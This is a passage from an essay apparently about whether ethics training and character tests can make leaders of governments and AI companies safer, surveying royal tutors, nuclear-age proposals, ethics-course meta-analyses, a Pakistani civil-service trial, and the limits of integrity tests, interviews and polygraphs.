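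Plato returned in 361 BC and tested Dionysius by describing how long and laborious the study of philosophy would be. He expected a genuine student to be eager to begin and a dabbler to give up. Dionysius replied that he already knew the most important parts. Plato took this as a failure, but he had no power to remove his pupil, and Dionysius kept him from leaving until friends in another city arranged his release.

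In AD 49 Agrippina, the wife of the emperor Claudius, made the philosopher Seneca tutor to her eleven-year-old son, Nero, who became emperor five years later. Seneca wrote *On Clemency* for Nero and praised him in it for never having shed a citizen's blood. Nero's stepbrother and rival Britannicus had died suddenly at dinner not long before, and Roman historians say that Nero poisoned him. In 59 Nero had his mother killed, and according to Tacitus, Seneca wrote the letter that justified it to the Senate. Six years later Nero ordered Seneca to kill himself.

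It is unclear how much ethics Nero learned. His biographer Suetonius says that Agrippina steered him away from philosophy as unsuitable for a future ruler. His first years as emperor went fairly well, but Seneca and Burrus, the commander of the imperial guard, did much of the governing. Those years may show the value of good advisers to a teenage emperor rather than any change their teaching made in him.

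Erasmus, the Dutch humanist, wrote *The Education of a Christian Prince* (1516) for the future emperor Charles V. He argued that where people cannot choose their prince, they should choose his tutor as carefully as they would have chosen him. The tutor should start when the prince is an infant, before bad opinions take hold, and teach him that he rules for his subjects' benefit. Erasmus devoted a chapter to flatterers and ended with a plea against war. Charles was already sixteen and had had other tutors. He spent much of his reign at war, but he had inherited lands in several parts of Europe and a long rivalry with France, so a more peaceful man might have fought many of the same wars.

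Cases like these are weak evidence that nobody can teach a ruler to be good. Suppose moral tutoring cut the number of princes who became tyrants from 20 in every 100 to 10. That would be a remarkable success, but historians would still have ten failures to write about. The ten princes whom tutoring had kept from tyranny would look like ordinary decent kings, and nobody could tell which ones they were.

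Famous cases also lack a comparison group, because almost every prince had a tutor. Marcus Aurelius had Stoic teachers and ruled conscientiously. He chose teachers carefully for his son Commodus, who became one of Rome's most notorious emperors. To separate the effect of teaching from that of temperament and upbringing, historians would need cases such as princes who lost a good tutor by chance, similar to the accidental deaths that Jones and Olken used. The stories do show fairly clearly that tutors were in a weak position, since Plato could not leave Syracuse and Seneca praised Nero's mercy after Nero was suspected of murder.

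### Proposals for the nuclear age

After 1945, a few leaders could kill millions of people within hours, and some thinkers concluded that teaching would not be enough. One was the psychologist Kenneth B. Clark, whose research on black children's view of themselves had helped persuade the US Supreme Court to end school segregation. In his September 1971 address as outgoing president of the American Psychological Association, he proposed that everyone who held or sought great power should have to "accept and use the earliest perfected form of psychotechnological, biochemical intervention". The treatment was meant to ensure that they used their power well and to reduce or block its destructive use. An interviewer later read the passage back to him for Columbia University Libraries' *Kenneth Clark* (2006).

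Clark said that 90% of the press clippings he received were negative, and he called the proposal probably the most misunderstood idea he had ever communicated. In an interview with the journalist Willem Oltmans for *On Growth* (1974), he rejected the newspapers' phrase "peace pill" and said he was calling for serious research. He wanted to begin with leaders rather than criminals because he thought a small number of leaders now posed the immediate danger to mankind, and that political competition rewarded aggression and a kind of insensitivity that people mistook for realism. He had done no experiments himself. He relied on work by the neuroscientist José Delgado, who had shown that stimulating parts of the brain could change emotions, but this fell far short of a drug that could make a head of government kinder without impairing his judgement.

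The main objection concerns who would give out the drug. If it were voluntary, the leaders who most needed it would refuse it, as Time's *American Notes* pointed out. If it were compulsory, the people who dispensed it would dominate the leaders. Clark told Oltmans that the research should be international, perhaps under the United Nations, so that no country could control it. That would also help reduce the risk that a country whose leaders took the drug would be at a disadvantage against one whose leaders did not. It would not settle who could order a president to take the drug, or who would check that person.

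Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and expert on negotiation, suggested changing the moment of decision instead of the leader. In *Preventing nuclear war* (March 1981), he complained that people who concentrate on military hardware ignore the human side of the problem. An American president needs codes to fire nuclear weapons, and an officer carries them in a case. Fisher proposed putting the code in a capsule implanted next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would carry a large butcher's knife, and the president would have to personally kill the volunteer before launching the weapons, and so see what an innocent death is. Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were appalled and replied that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement and that "he might never push the button" (quoted in Wellerstein, 2012, *The Heart of Deterrence*).

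Their remark raises a serious objection, because nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that the president would retaliate. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, lists this among the arguments for leaving the decision to one person, since extra steps might make an enemy think that it could disable the system or that no decision would come. An enemy might, for instance, try to kill the volunteer. Fisher's device would also restrain a callous president less than one who recoils from violence, though the callous one is the greater worry.

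According to Wellerstein, the physicist Owen Chamberlain had a related idea in the mid-1980s. The 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower would each send a relative to live in the other, so that anyone who started a nuclear war would endanger his own family. Chamberlain admitted it was a gimmick. Unlike Fisher's volunteer, the scheme could work on a leader who cared about his relatives but not about strangers.

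The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a broader case, first in a 2008 article and then in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care mostly about those close to them and about the near future, and respond weakly to large numbers of victims. Doing great harm is also generally easier than doing an equal amount of good, and as technology advances, ever smaller groups can cause a catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu conclude that societies should look for ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, including drugs or genetic methods if researchers can make them safe and effective. They propose this for whole populations because voters share these limits with their leaders. In 2008 they suggested that safe enhancements should be compulsory, because the people who most need them are the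 least likely to want them.

The philosopher John Harris objects that this would take away people's freedom to do wrong, and that there is no virtue in doing what one must. Persson and Savulescu reply that a person with stronger sympathy still acts for reasons and is no less free than someone who was born kind. Harris's objection carries less weight for leaders than for the public, because nobody has to become a head of state, and a ruler's freedom to start a catastrophe matters little compared with the lives of the people it would kill. His point that moral behaviour depends on reasoning as well as feeling is harder to answer, because a well-meaning leader with more sympathy but no better judgement may still do harm.

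### Who does the testing, and what lasts

In most of these schemes, the ruler controlled the people who were supposed to test or improve rulers. Kautilya's spies reported to the king. Chinese examiners served an emperor who never sat an examination, and the censors, whose job was to report misconduct by other officials, served him too. An ethics teacher whom a chief executive can hire and dismiss would be in a position like Seneca's, though with less personally at stake. Athens was different because no official appointed its examiners and auditors, who were ordinary citizens, many of them chosen by lot. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge a similar problem with their own proposal, since the people who develop and apply moral enhancements would be as morally limited as everyone else.

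Whoever controls a test tends to decide what counts as virtue. Athenian examiners asked about military service and the family's gods. Kautilya considered a minister pure if he would not betray his king. Plato wanted his guardians to believe, if possible, a "noble lie" that a god had mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule. The founder of the Ming dynasty went further and censored the *Mencius*, a core examination text. In 1394 a scholar acting on his orders cut about 85 passages, including the statement that the people matter more than the ruler. A government that set the ethics examination for the heads of AI companies would also be tempted to define virtue in its own favor, and might come to treat cooperation with it as a sign of good character.

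Audits of officials have outlasted attempts to measure their virtue. China gave up grading men's character and marked their essays instead, and nobody adopted Plato's trials or Clark's drug. States still audit officials' accounts and prosecute those who take bribes. One likely reason is that an auditor only has to compare what an official did with what the rules required, not predict what he will do. Even a dishonest official has a reason to behave well if he expects an audit. The same explanation fits the Athenian scrutiny before office, which lasted about as long as the Athenian audit and mostly covered facts that witnesses could confirm.

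But an audit after office works only if the leader leaves office and the auditors are still there when he does. It could not punish a leader who had used powerful AI to make himself impossible to remove, and no penalty could make up for a catastrophe the way a tenfold repayment makes up for a theft. Aristotle records that the Athenian Council also chose ten of its own members by lot to check the accounts of serving officials ten times a year.

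## What ethics training changes in the people who take it

Many modern studies have compared people who received moral teaching with similar people who did not, which historians of royal tutors cannot do. Most of the studies involved university students, and a few involved soldiers, financial advisers or government officials. None of the studies below involved the head of a large company or government, so the evidence bears on AI leaders only indirectly.

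### From knowing a rule to acting on it

Ethics training has to succeed at several steps before it changes what a leader does. An executive deciding whether to approve the release of a new AI model, for example, needs to know the relevant rules, such as her company's limit on unauthorised behaviour by its models. She has to notice that a decision her staff present as a scheduling matter also affects other people's safety. Then she must reason well about it and care enough about the answer to accept a delay. Finally, she has to order the delay while investors and colleagues press her not to.

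The psychologist James Rest described a similar sequence in 1986, made up of moral sensitivity (noticing), moral judgement, moral motivation and moral character (acting well consistently). *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions* (Gulseren and Turner, 2019) explains that sensitivity and judgement are easier to teach, since short sessions can improve them. Courses that aim at motivation and character take more time and effort, and fewer teachers attempt them.

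A student can improve at one step without improving at the next. A leader who is knowingly reckless fails at the motivation step, which few courses try to change.

### What the reviews counted as success

*A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (Waples, Antes and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 25 programmes and found a minimal effect overall. Naidoo (2020), in *Max. Classroom Capacity*, reports that the meta-analysis found a medium to large effect on moral reasoning, a small one on awareness of ethical issues and no beneficial effect on behaviour. Only two of the studies measured behaviour, so this is very weak evidence that training fails to change it.

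Medeiros and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis in 2017, covering 83 studies of business ethics teaching. They used a measure called Cohen's d, which for a trained and an untrained group is

d = (average score with training − average score without) / standard deviation

Gulseren and Turner's review reports effect sizes (d) of 0.46 for "behavioural" outcomes and 0.16 for attitudes. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.46 means the average trainee scores higher than about 68% of untrained people, and a d of 0.16 means higher than about 56%. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

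The 0.46 sounds like good news about conduct, but Medeiros and colleagues counted moral reasoning and ethical decision-making as behavioural outcomes. Someone who gave better answers to a written case could raise the score without acting any differently at work. Their results also varied widely with the audience and the length of the course:

| Trainees or course length | d for reasoning, decisions and behaviour | d for attitudes, awareness and judgement |
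|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| MBA students | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Working professionals | 1.11 | 0.13 |
| 1–3 hours | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 4–9 hours | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 10–24 hours | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 25–44 hours | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 45 hours or more | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The figure for professionals is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train leaders. Experienced people may learn more because they can connect a case to decisions they have made. But professionals probably attend short workshops about their own jobs more often than students do, and the organisers may test them on what they have just practised. Longer courses also differ from shorter ones in many ways besides length, so the table does not show that a tenth hour of teaching does harm.

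Gulseren and Turner also report two less encouraging results from ethics courses in the sciences. The average effect was 0.52 when students volunteered and 0.26 when they had to attend. Training for leaders, like Clark's drug, may have to be compulsory to reach those who most need it, and compulsory training may do less for them. The effect was also larger when a study's author had taught the course (0.61) than when somebody else had (0.29). Authors may be unusually keen teachers, but they may also have judged their own work generously.

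### What people did afterwards

A few researchers have measured conduct directly. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, studied a 2010 change to an exam that qualifies investment advisers in the United States. The change reduced the material on rules and ethics and added technical material. Among advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year, those who had passed the older version were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct.

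This is better evidence than a classroom test because it concerns what advisers did in their jobs. Kowaleski and colleagues argue that studying for the older exam changed what advisers thought acceptable as well as which rules they knew. Those advisers were also more likely to leave employers that were going through scandals, and these departures predicted future scandals. However, advisers were not randomly assigned to an exam. Those who took the older version had qualified earlier, and the comparison may not have removed every other difference between the groups.

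Warner and colleagues (2011) studied a US Army brigade partway through a 15-month deployment in Iraq, where leaders trained their soldiers by showing them film clips and leading discussions about them. In an anonymous survey before the training, 13.6% of soldiers reported unnecessary damage to private property. Three months after it, 5% of another sample from the brigade did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%. Naidoo cites the study as evidence that training can reduce unethical behaviour.

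Warner and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so the fall in violence in Iraq at the time could explain some of the improvement. They also relied on soldiers' own reports, and training that makes misconduct less acceptable may make people less willing to admit to it. Even if the whole improvement was real, the discussions were led by commanders who could punish the soldiers, and a president has no commander.

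Ethics professors have had far more moral education than any leader is likely to receive. In a 2014 study, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed professors at American universities. Sixty per cent of ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a rate not detectably different from that of the other groups. The ethicists also behaved much like their colleagues on other measures, such as voting and answering students' emails.

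Schwitzgebel later ran an experiment with the philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who is known for his arguments against eating meat. They assigned 1,332 students to read about and discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also checked receipts from campus restaurants. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat, and stayed at 52% among the rest.

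The experiment is stronger evidence about teaching than the comparison between ethicists and their colleagues, since ethicists might have behaved worse without their training. Students may have responded because the class concerned a choice they would face at lunch. A general course in moral philosophy might do less for an AI executive than an hour on a release she has to approve or delay next week. But a student can easily buy a different lunch, whereas delaying a release can cost a company a lot of money.

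### Pakistan's "junior ministers"

The closest test on government officials took place at a training academy in Pakistan. The 213 trainees, drawn from 14,521 candidates, were new civil servants, mostly in their twenties, who had just passed a competitive entrance examination. *Altruism in Governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) calls them "junior ministers" and "deputy ministers", which makes them sound like politicians. *Training Effective Altruism* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2022), an earlier working paper on the same trial, gives their official title as Assistant Commissioner. They would go on to help run local services and settle disputes, and might one day reach senior posts.

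The researchers randomly assigned the trainees to four groups of 53 or 54. One group watched a lecture of about 18 minutes on why empathy would help their careers, with stories of admired officials and evidence from business. Another learned that empathy is a skill people can develop. A combined group heard both messages, and a comparison group watched a lecture on macroeconomics. Everyone wrote a short summary and took part in an online discussion two weeks later.

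Only the lecture on empathy and careers had clear effects. Trainees who watched it gave away more in games about sharing money, and the researchers estimated that altruism rose overall by at least 0.4 standard deviations. These trainees also appeared less likely to lie about the roll of a die when a higher number paid more. About two months after the lectures, blood bank volunteers telephoned all the trainees. Those who had watched the careers lecture were about 25 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to agree to donate, but only when the caller asked for their own blood type.

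Later the academy let trainees choose between visiting an orphanage and hearing a talk by a senior official. The careers group was about 20 percentage points more likely both to choose the orphanage and to volunteer to teach for a week in a poor school. They also scored about half a standard deviation higher on the academy's teamwork assessment. They did no better in research methods, which suggests that the lecture had not simply made them work harder.

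These results are remarkable for so short a lecture, and some come from the academy's own records. But the blood bank counted promises and appointments, not actual donations. Only half of each group heard a request for their own blood type, so that comparison involves about 26 people on each side. The combined group's result is also hard to explain, because its members heard the argument about careers too but showed no clear change.

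Mehmood and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. In their version, the amount of good a person does, a, is

a = (v + wy)/k + m/(1 + θ²y²)

Here v is how much he cares about doing good for its own sake, y is the outside reward for it, w is how much he cares about that reward, and k is how burdensome the effort is. In the second term, which concerns his image, m is how much he wants to appear good, and a higher θ makes it harder for observers to tell whether he acts from kindness or for the reward.

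The lecture on careers raises y, which increases the first term but shrinks the second, because kindness that helps someone's career is weaker evidence of a kind character. The lecture on developing empathy may raise θ, since one good deed reveals less about a character that can change. The two messages might therefore have cancelled each other out in the combined group.

The researchers concede that the model's predictions are ambiguous, so it could have fitted other results too. With only about 53 people in each group, chance could also explain the findings. Before the trial, the researchers registered only broad classes of outcomes, which left them some freedom in choosing measures. The main results stayed statistically significant after they corrected for testing 36 outcomes, but the researchers still ask for replications before anyone assumes the effects would be as large elsewhere.

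### The result missing from the published article

Mehmood and colleagues report the finding most relevant to government only in their working paper. They report that about a year after the training, officials who had heard the lecture on careers were roughly twice as likely as the comparison group to ask the finance ministry for money to renovate orphanages and schools, and recommended at least four times as much funding. The effect appeared only among those who had also received *Mindsight*, a popular book about empathy.

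The published article reports no policy choices, so the claim that an ethics lecture changed government policy is much less secure than the published findings. The omission does not show that the result was wrong, since authors drop results for many reasons, including lack of space. The working paper also describes shopping vouchers as rewards in the games, while the article calls the games "non-incentivized". This difference matters because being generous takes little sacrifice when no money is at stake.

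The policy result is harder to interpret because trainees who did not receive *Mindsight* received *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to methods for telling cause from correlation. In a related trial at the same academy, described in the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, the same researchers treated the econometrics book as the training and *Mindsight* as the alternative. They were testing whether learning about evidence would change officials' policy choices. If it does, either book could have caused a difference between the two groups of readers.

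In *Altruism and Policy*, a plan written before the analysis, the researchers later proposed using government audits to see how the officials spent money across 12 departments in their first two years. They expected the training to increase spending on health and education. Audited spending would be stronger evidence than answers in a game or a letter asking for funds.

### Who chooses the moral content

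American judges provide better evidence that a short course can change the decisions of people who already have power. From 1976 to 1999, a programme founded by the law professor Henry Manne taught economics to federal judges, usually for about two weeks. By 1990 roughly 40% of federal judges had attended. In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu found that after attending, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed longer criminal sentences.

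Judges chose whether to attend, so some may already have been changing their minds. Different cases are unlikely to explain the change in rulings, because courts often assign cases to judges at random. Federal judges also have jobs for life and little reason to please a teacher. If a two-week economics course changed their rulings, a course might also influence a chief executive.

People could disagree about whether the change was an improvement. Businesses and conservative foundations helped pay for the programme. Those who think agencies regulate too much could see it as successful education, while those who favour stricter regulation could see it as lobbying. A course for AI leaders would raise the same problem, and the more effective it was, the more it would matter who wrote it.

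It would be hard to write a neutral syllabus. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a course that stressed obedience to elected governments would have favoured the Pentagon, and one that stressed individual conscience would have favoured Anthropic. A course that taught leaders to do whatever produces the most good might even encourage someone who believed only he could prevent a catastrophe. A company that wrote its own syllabus could present its commercial strategy as a moral duty.

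The Pakistan trial shows that the same moral lesson can be labeled in different ways. In the working paper, Mehmood and colleagues presented the lecture on careers as training in effective altruism, a movement associated with Singer that uses evidence to find out how to do the most good. In the published article, they describe it as a lesson in the usefulness of empathy. Singer asks people to make sacrifices for strangers, but the lecture argued that empathy would benefit the officials themselves. Officials who accepted that argument might stop being kind when it no longer benefited them.

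### Teaching method or perspective instead

Some teachers would avoid this problem by leaving out doctrine and teaching leaders how to think. They could ask a leader to look for evidence against her plan, state the strongest objection to it and predict who would be harmed if she were wrong. In *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen argue similarly for teaching officials about causal evidence, since policymakers often cling to their first opinion and find reasons to justify it. A leader who learned to check her assumptions could make better decisions whatever her moral views.

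But Manne's programme also taught a method. Judges learned economic tools for comparing costs and benefits, and their teachers did not have to tell them how to rule. Their rulings still moved in one political direction, perhaps because the method drew their attention to some considerations and away from others. A leader who learned to weigh only what can be measured might give too little weight to a loss of privacy or democratic control.

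Others would teach leaders to imagine a decision from the position of someone it affects. This perspective-taking requires less agreement on moral theory, and the blood-bank result gives it some support, since the trainees responded when they could see that someone needed their particular help. But the teacher must decide whose perspectives to include. An executive might consider her customers and employees but forget people in other countries, or those who will live with the consequences decades later. And a manipulative leader who understands other people better may only become better at deceiving them.

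Teaching leaders a method of reasoning is still safer than teaching them a single doctrine, because they can use the method to question their teacher's conclusions. A course could reduce the remaining bias by publishing its syllabus and funders and by hiring teachers who disagree. Disagreement may also make the course more effective. In the figures from Medeiros and colleagues, courses with debates had an effect of 0.74 on reasoning, decisions and behaviour, compared with 0.51 for courses with lectures. The courses differed in other ways too, so the debates may not explain the whole difference.

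### Exercises for people who oversee AI

Some ancient philosophers thought that people had to practise ethics as well as study it. In *On Anger*, Seneca describes reviewing his day every night and asking himself which fault he had resisted. People who oversee AI could also practise ethics by repeatedly working through the kinds of decision they actually make.

Before seeing any test results, an executive could write down how much unauthorised behaviour by a model would lead her to delay its release. If the results exceeded her limit and she still wanted to go ahead, she would have to explain to colleagues what had changed her mind. The exercise would give her practice at keeping to a judgement under pressure and leave a record that a board could read.

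Government officials and company executives could exchange roles in training. An official considering an order like the Commerce Department's June directive might have to argue for customers who would lose a service that night, and an executive who wanted to resist the order might have to make the government's case. They should do this before an emergency, since hardly anyone will have time during one.

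Exercises can also help people in less senior posts, such as staff who approve the actions of AI agents. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them carefully. A supervisor could insert staged requests that staff ought to refuse, then discuss any that they missed. The staff would know that some requests were staged and that the purpose was to help them notice harmful ones, unlike the ministers whom Kautilya's agents tempted.

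Gulseren and Turner report that ethics training worked better with moderately complex cases than with very complex ones (effects of 0.66 and 0.33), and that highly emotional cases had a weaker effect than calmer ones. A plain account of a release decision may teach more than a frightening film about the end of the world. These figures come from students and professionals in other fields. To learn whether exercises work for AI overseers, companies would have to compare the later decisions of staff who did the exercises with those of similar staff who did not.

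### How far this carries to a chief executive or a president

The studies justify some confidence that ethics training can change conduct, but very little about how much it would change a head of government's conduct. The Pakistani trainees were at the start of their careers and knew that the academy was assessing them, so they had good reason to take an interest in advice on how to get ahead. A president probably has less reason to, having already reached the top job, and may have got there without much empathy.

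The decisions also differ. An investment adviser faces similar situations repeatedly, and written rules usually settle what counts as misconduct. Few rules cover how much risk to the public a chief executive may accept when she releases a new model. She may also make only a handful of such decisions in her career, under far more pressure than a student choosing lunch. The judges are closer to her in seniority, but in their course they learned a way of analysing cases and were not asked to give up money or power.

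Even a large average improvement might leave considerable danger. Suppose 20 leaders each make one critical decision a year, and each has a 4% chance of deciding recklessly. The chance of at least one reckless decision that year is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. If training cut each leader's risk by a quarter, as the exam seems to have cut advisers' misconduct, the chance would fall to about 46%. That would be a great benefit for a few hours of teaching, but it would not make it safe to remove other protections. The calculation also assumes that training helps every leader equally, when it may help conscientious leaders most and do little for the few who cause most of the risk.

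Training may work better for people who may become leaders later, and for an AI company's researchers, than for current leaders. The researchers already have some power over their chief executive because they can threaten to leave, and employers can more easily require both groups to attend. The advisers whom Kowaleski and colleagues studied did not run their firms, but those who had studied more ethics were more likely to leave when their employers got into trouble.

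## How well tests of character identify dangerous leaders

Ethics training may do little for the few leaders who cause most of the risk, so a vetting scheme would have to find those people before they take office. Psychologists, employers and security agencies have several ways of judging a candidate's character, but none was designed for the head of an AI company or a government. Researchers have mostly tested whether these methods predict theft, absence or poor work among ordinary employees.

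Researchers usually report a test's validity, which is the correlation between people's scores and their later conduct. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict conduct at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Squaring the validity gives the share of the variation in conduct that the scores account for, so scores with a validity of 0.3 account for 9% of it.

### Questionnaires

An integrity test is a questionnaire that employers use to predict dishonesty at work. Some contain direct questions about theft, and others cover traits such as reliability. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 validity figures and estimated that the tests predicted supervisors' ratings of job performance with a validity of 0.41, which is high for a questionnaire.

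Much of the evidence on integrity tests came from companies that sell them. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, 2012) therefore included only 104 studies that met professional standards, and they estimated the tests' validity for job performance at 0.15. The figure was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by other researchers. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (*Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, 2012) objected that this analysis covered only part of the evidence and included some questionnaires that were not integrity tests. Van Iddekinge's team (*The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, 2012) replied that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their criteria.

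A later estimate of the validity of integrity tests for predicting job performance is 0.31, which falls between the two. Employers tend to hire people with good scores, so scores vary less among staff than among applicants, and reviewers adjust validities upwards to allow for this. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which produced the later estimate, argued that earlier reviewers had made the adjustment in many cases where it did not apply. The tests also work much better in some settings than in others. Based on the estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), they would have a validity below 0.05, which is close to useless, in about one setting in ten.

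Misconduct is more relevant to vetting than job performance. Van Iddekinge and his co-authors found that the tests had an overall validity of 0.32 for misconduct at work, but the result depended heavily on how the misconduct was measured. The figure was 0.42 when employees described their own behaviour, 0.11 when other people did, and 0.15 when researchers used company records. A person who admits to bad attitudes on a test will probably also admit to bad behaviour in a survey, and a liar may conceal both, which would inflate the 0.42. Company records miss most of what employees do wrong, which lowers the 0.15, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

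Questionnaires about dark traits have the same weakness. Walker and MacCann (2024), in *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality*, asked 834 students to complete several of them. Some answered honestly, some as if they wanted an attractive job, and the rest as if they wanted to avoid an unattractive one. Students pretending to want the job lowered their scores most on one scale, where they averaged 1.22 standard deviations below the students who answered honestly. If a man in the top 1% for a dark trait lowered his score by that much while everyone else answered honestly, he would rank around the top 13%, and an examiner who rejected only the most extreme scorers would pass him.

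People differ in how much they fake, so faking can change how candidates rank, and the examiner cannot correct for it just by moving the cut-off. Real applicants fake too. Anglim et al. (2017) compared 1,613 applicants with 1,613 people who took the same personality test for research, and the applicants scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on honesty and humility. The applicants may have been more honest, but it is more likely that they faked their answers to get the job.

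Candidates also choose which traits to hide. *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by the psychologists Bojana Dinić and Irena Boskovic, in which 104 people in Serbia answered personality questions once honestly and once as if applying for a job. In the job condition, their psychopathy and sadism scores fell, and their Machiavellianism scores stayed the same. Their narcissism scores rose, perhaps because they thought employers want confident people. Participants who scored higher on Machiavellianism when answering honestly exaggerated their warmth less than others did, and the researchers suggest they knew that seeming too good would look suspicious. The sample was small and mostly young women, so this is only weak evidence about strategic liars.

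Psychologists have tried to make questionnaires harder to fake. In a forced-choice test, a candidate has to choose between statements that sound about equally good or bad, so she can't just agree with all the flattering ones. *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* found that people could still alter their scores on forced-choice tests of dark traits. Examiners can also ask candidates how much they know about a list of technical terms, some of which are made up. In *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, which put 259 people through a simulated selection process, those who claimed to know invented terms behaved worse afterward. This method is cheap and measures dishonesty directly, but it stops working once candidates have heard of it.

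Questionnaires can be useful when people have little reason to lie. In Punjab, Pakistan, researchers gave health officials personality tests, then sent them reports that highlighted clinics where three or more staff were absent. *Personalities and Public Sector Performance* (Rezaee, 2017) found that, in districts that used these reports, officials who scored one standard deviation higher on a combined index of traits such as conscientiousness reduced doctors' absence by a further 40 percentage points after a warning. An effect that large needs replication, but it suggests that personality can influence whether officials act on bad news, which matters a great deal in someone who receives safety reports about an AI model. However, the officials took the test for research. If their jobs had depended on it, many would presumably have claimed to be conscientious.

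### Interviews, former colleagues and background checks

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, and interviewers score the answers by fixed rules. Sackett's team estimates that structured interviews predict job performance with a validity of 0.42, the highest of any method they compared, against 0.19 for unstructured interviews. But a ruthless person can be very good at a job, so these figures are of limited use to a panel vetting leaders for dangerous traits. Candidates also lie to interviewers. Law et al. (2016) cite a finding that more than 90% of applicants admit to at least some faking in interviews.

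Interviewers can make lying riskier by asking about particular events. They could ask a chief executive to describe the last time an employee brought her serious bad news, and then call the employee. Sackett and his colleagues found that methods tied to a particular job generally predict performance better than tests of general traits. This suggests asking an AI leader how she handled earlier safety warnings rather than whether she is a caring person.

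Former colleagues have seen how a candidate behaves when nobody is scoring him. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, found that other people's ratings of a worker's personality predicted his job performance better than his own ratings did. But colleagues can lie too. Walker and MacCann's students also rated an imagined friend, and when they wanted the friend to get a job, they lowered his scores by up to 1.35 standard deviations. Althaus and Baumann point out that a malevolent person may have charmed his colleagues, or may bribe or manipulate them into lying for him.

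Who selects the raters matters a lot. A candidate will name people who like him or depend on him, but an examiner can include people who left his team early and ask several of them about the same incident. People with strong dark traits may have a history of quarrels, and colleagues did see the managers Babiak studied as worse team players. But a powerful man's colleagues may fear that he will work out who criticised him. So this method probably works best before a candidate becomes powerful, although people also have less reason to pay for it then.

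Background investigators look at what a candidate has done. For a top-secret security clearance in the United States, they may interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours and review medical and psychiatric records. It is hard to measure how well these investigations predict conduct, because agencies rarely learn how the candidates they rejected would have behaved. The most similar method with good data is a scored questionnaire about a person's life and work history, which has a validity of 0.38 for predicting job performance in Sackett's figures. The questionnaire relies on the candidate's own account, so an investigator who checks the facts might do better.

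Investigators can find only what somebody noticed and is willing to tell them. A legal settlement may stop a former employee from speaking. A candidate with no convictions or lawsuits may be decent, or he may never have had enough power to misuse. Some police forces address this problem by staging temptations for their own officers, much as Kautilya's agents did for ministers. A board could test a chief executive with a small bribe, but it could hardly stage a believable chance to seize a country.

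### Polygraphs and brain scans

A polygraph records signs of bodily arousal, such as heart rate, breathing and sweating, while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then infers from the charts whether the person lied. The most thorough review is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which a committee wrote for the US government. It found that in studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, examiners distinguished lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection.

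Polygraph examiners face a harder task in vetting than in investigating a crime. When they ask about a specific act, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", they know what a truthful answer would be. They don't know this when they ask whether a candidate has ever abused his authority, and two people who have done the same minor thing may react to that question very differently. Examiners screening people before employment must also predict future conduct from past conduct of another kind, and the National Research Council found no explicit, plausible theory that would justify doing so.

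Fear, anger and worry about a polygraph test can produce the same bodily signs as lying. The committee cited evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups may react in ways that look deceptive. A guilty person can also alter the readings deliberately, for example by doing mental arithmetic at the right moments. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

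Polygraphs do lead some people to confess, but this depends on their believing that the machine works, and the committee saw no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than a fake one. A calculating candidate who has read the research would have less reason to confess. The committee worried more about officials who trust the machine too much and relax other precautions once someone has passed. AI companies in the United States could rarely use polygraphs, because a 1988 law bars most private employers from giving lie-detector tests.

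Brain measures appeal to people who want a test that nobody can manipulate. Althaus and Baumann suggest that, with substantial scientific progress, scans might show whether a person feels pleasure, or no distress, at the sight of someone in pain. Researchers would first have to train the method on known cases, who are mostly people diagnosed with psychopathy and may differ from callous people without a diagnosis. An unusual brain response is also only a sign of how someone feels, and a surgeon may feel little distress at the sight of blood and still treat patients well.

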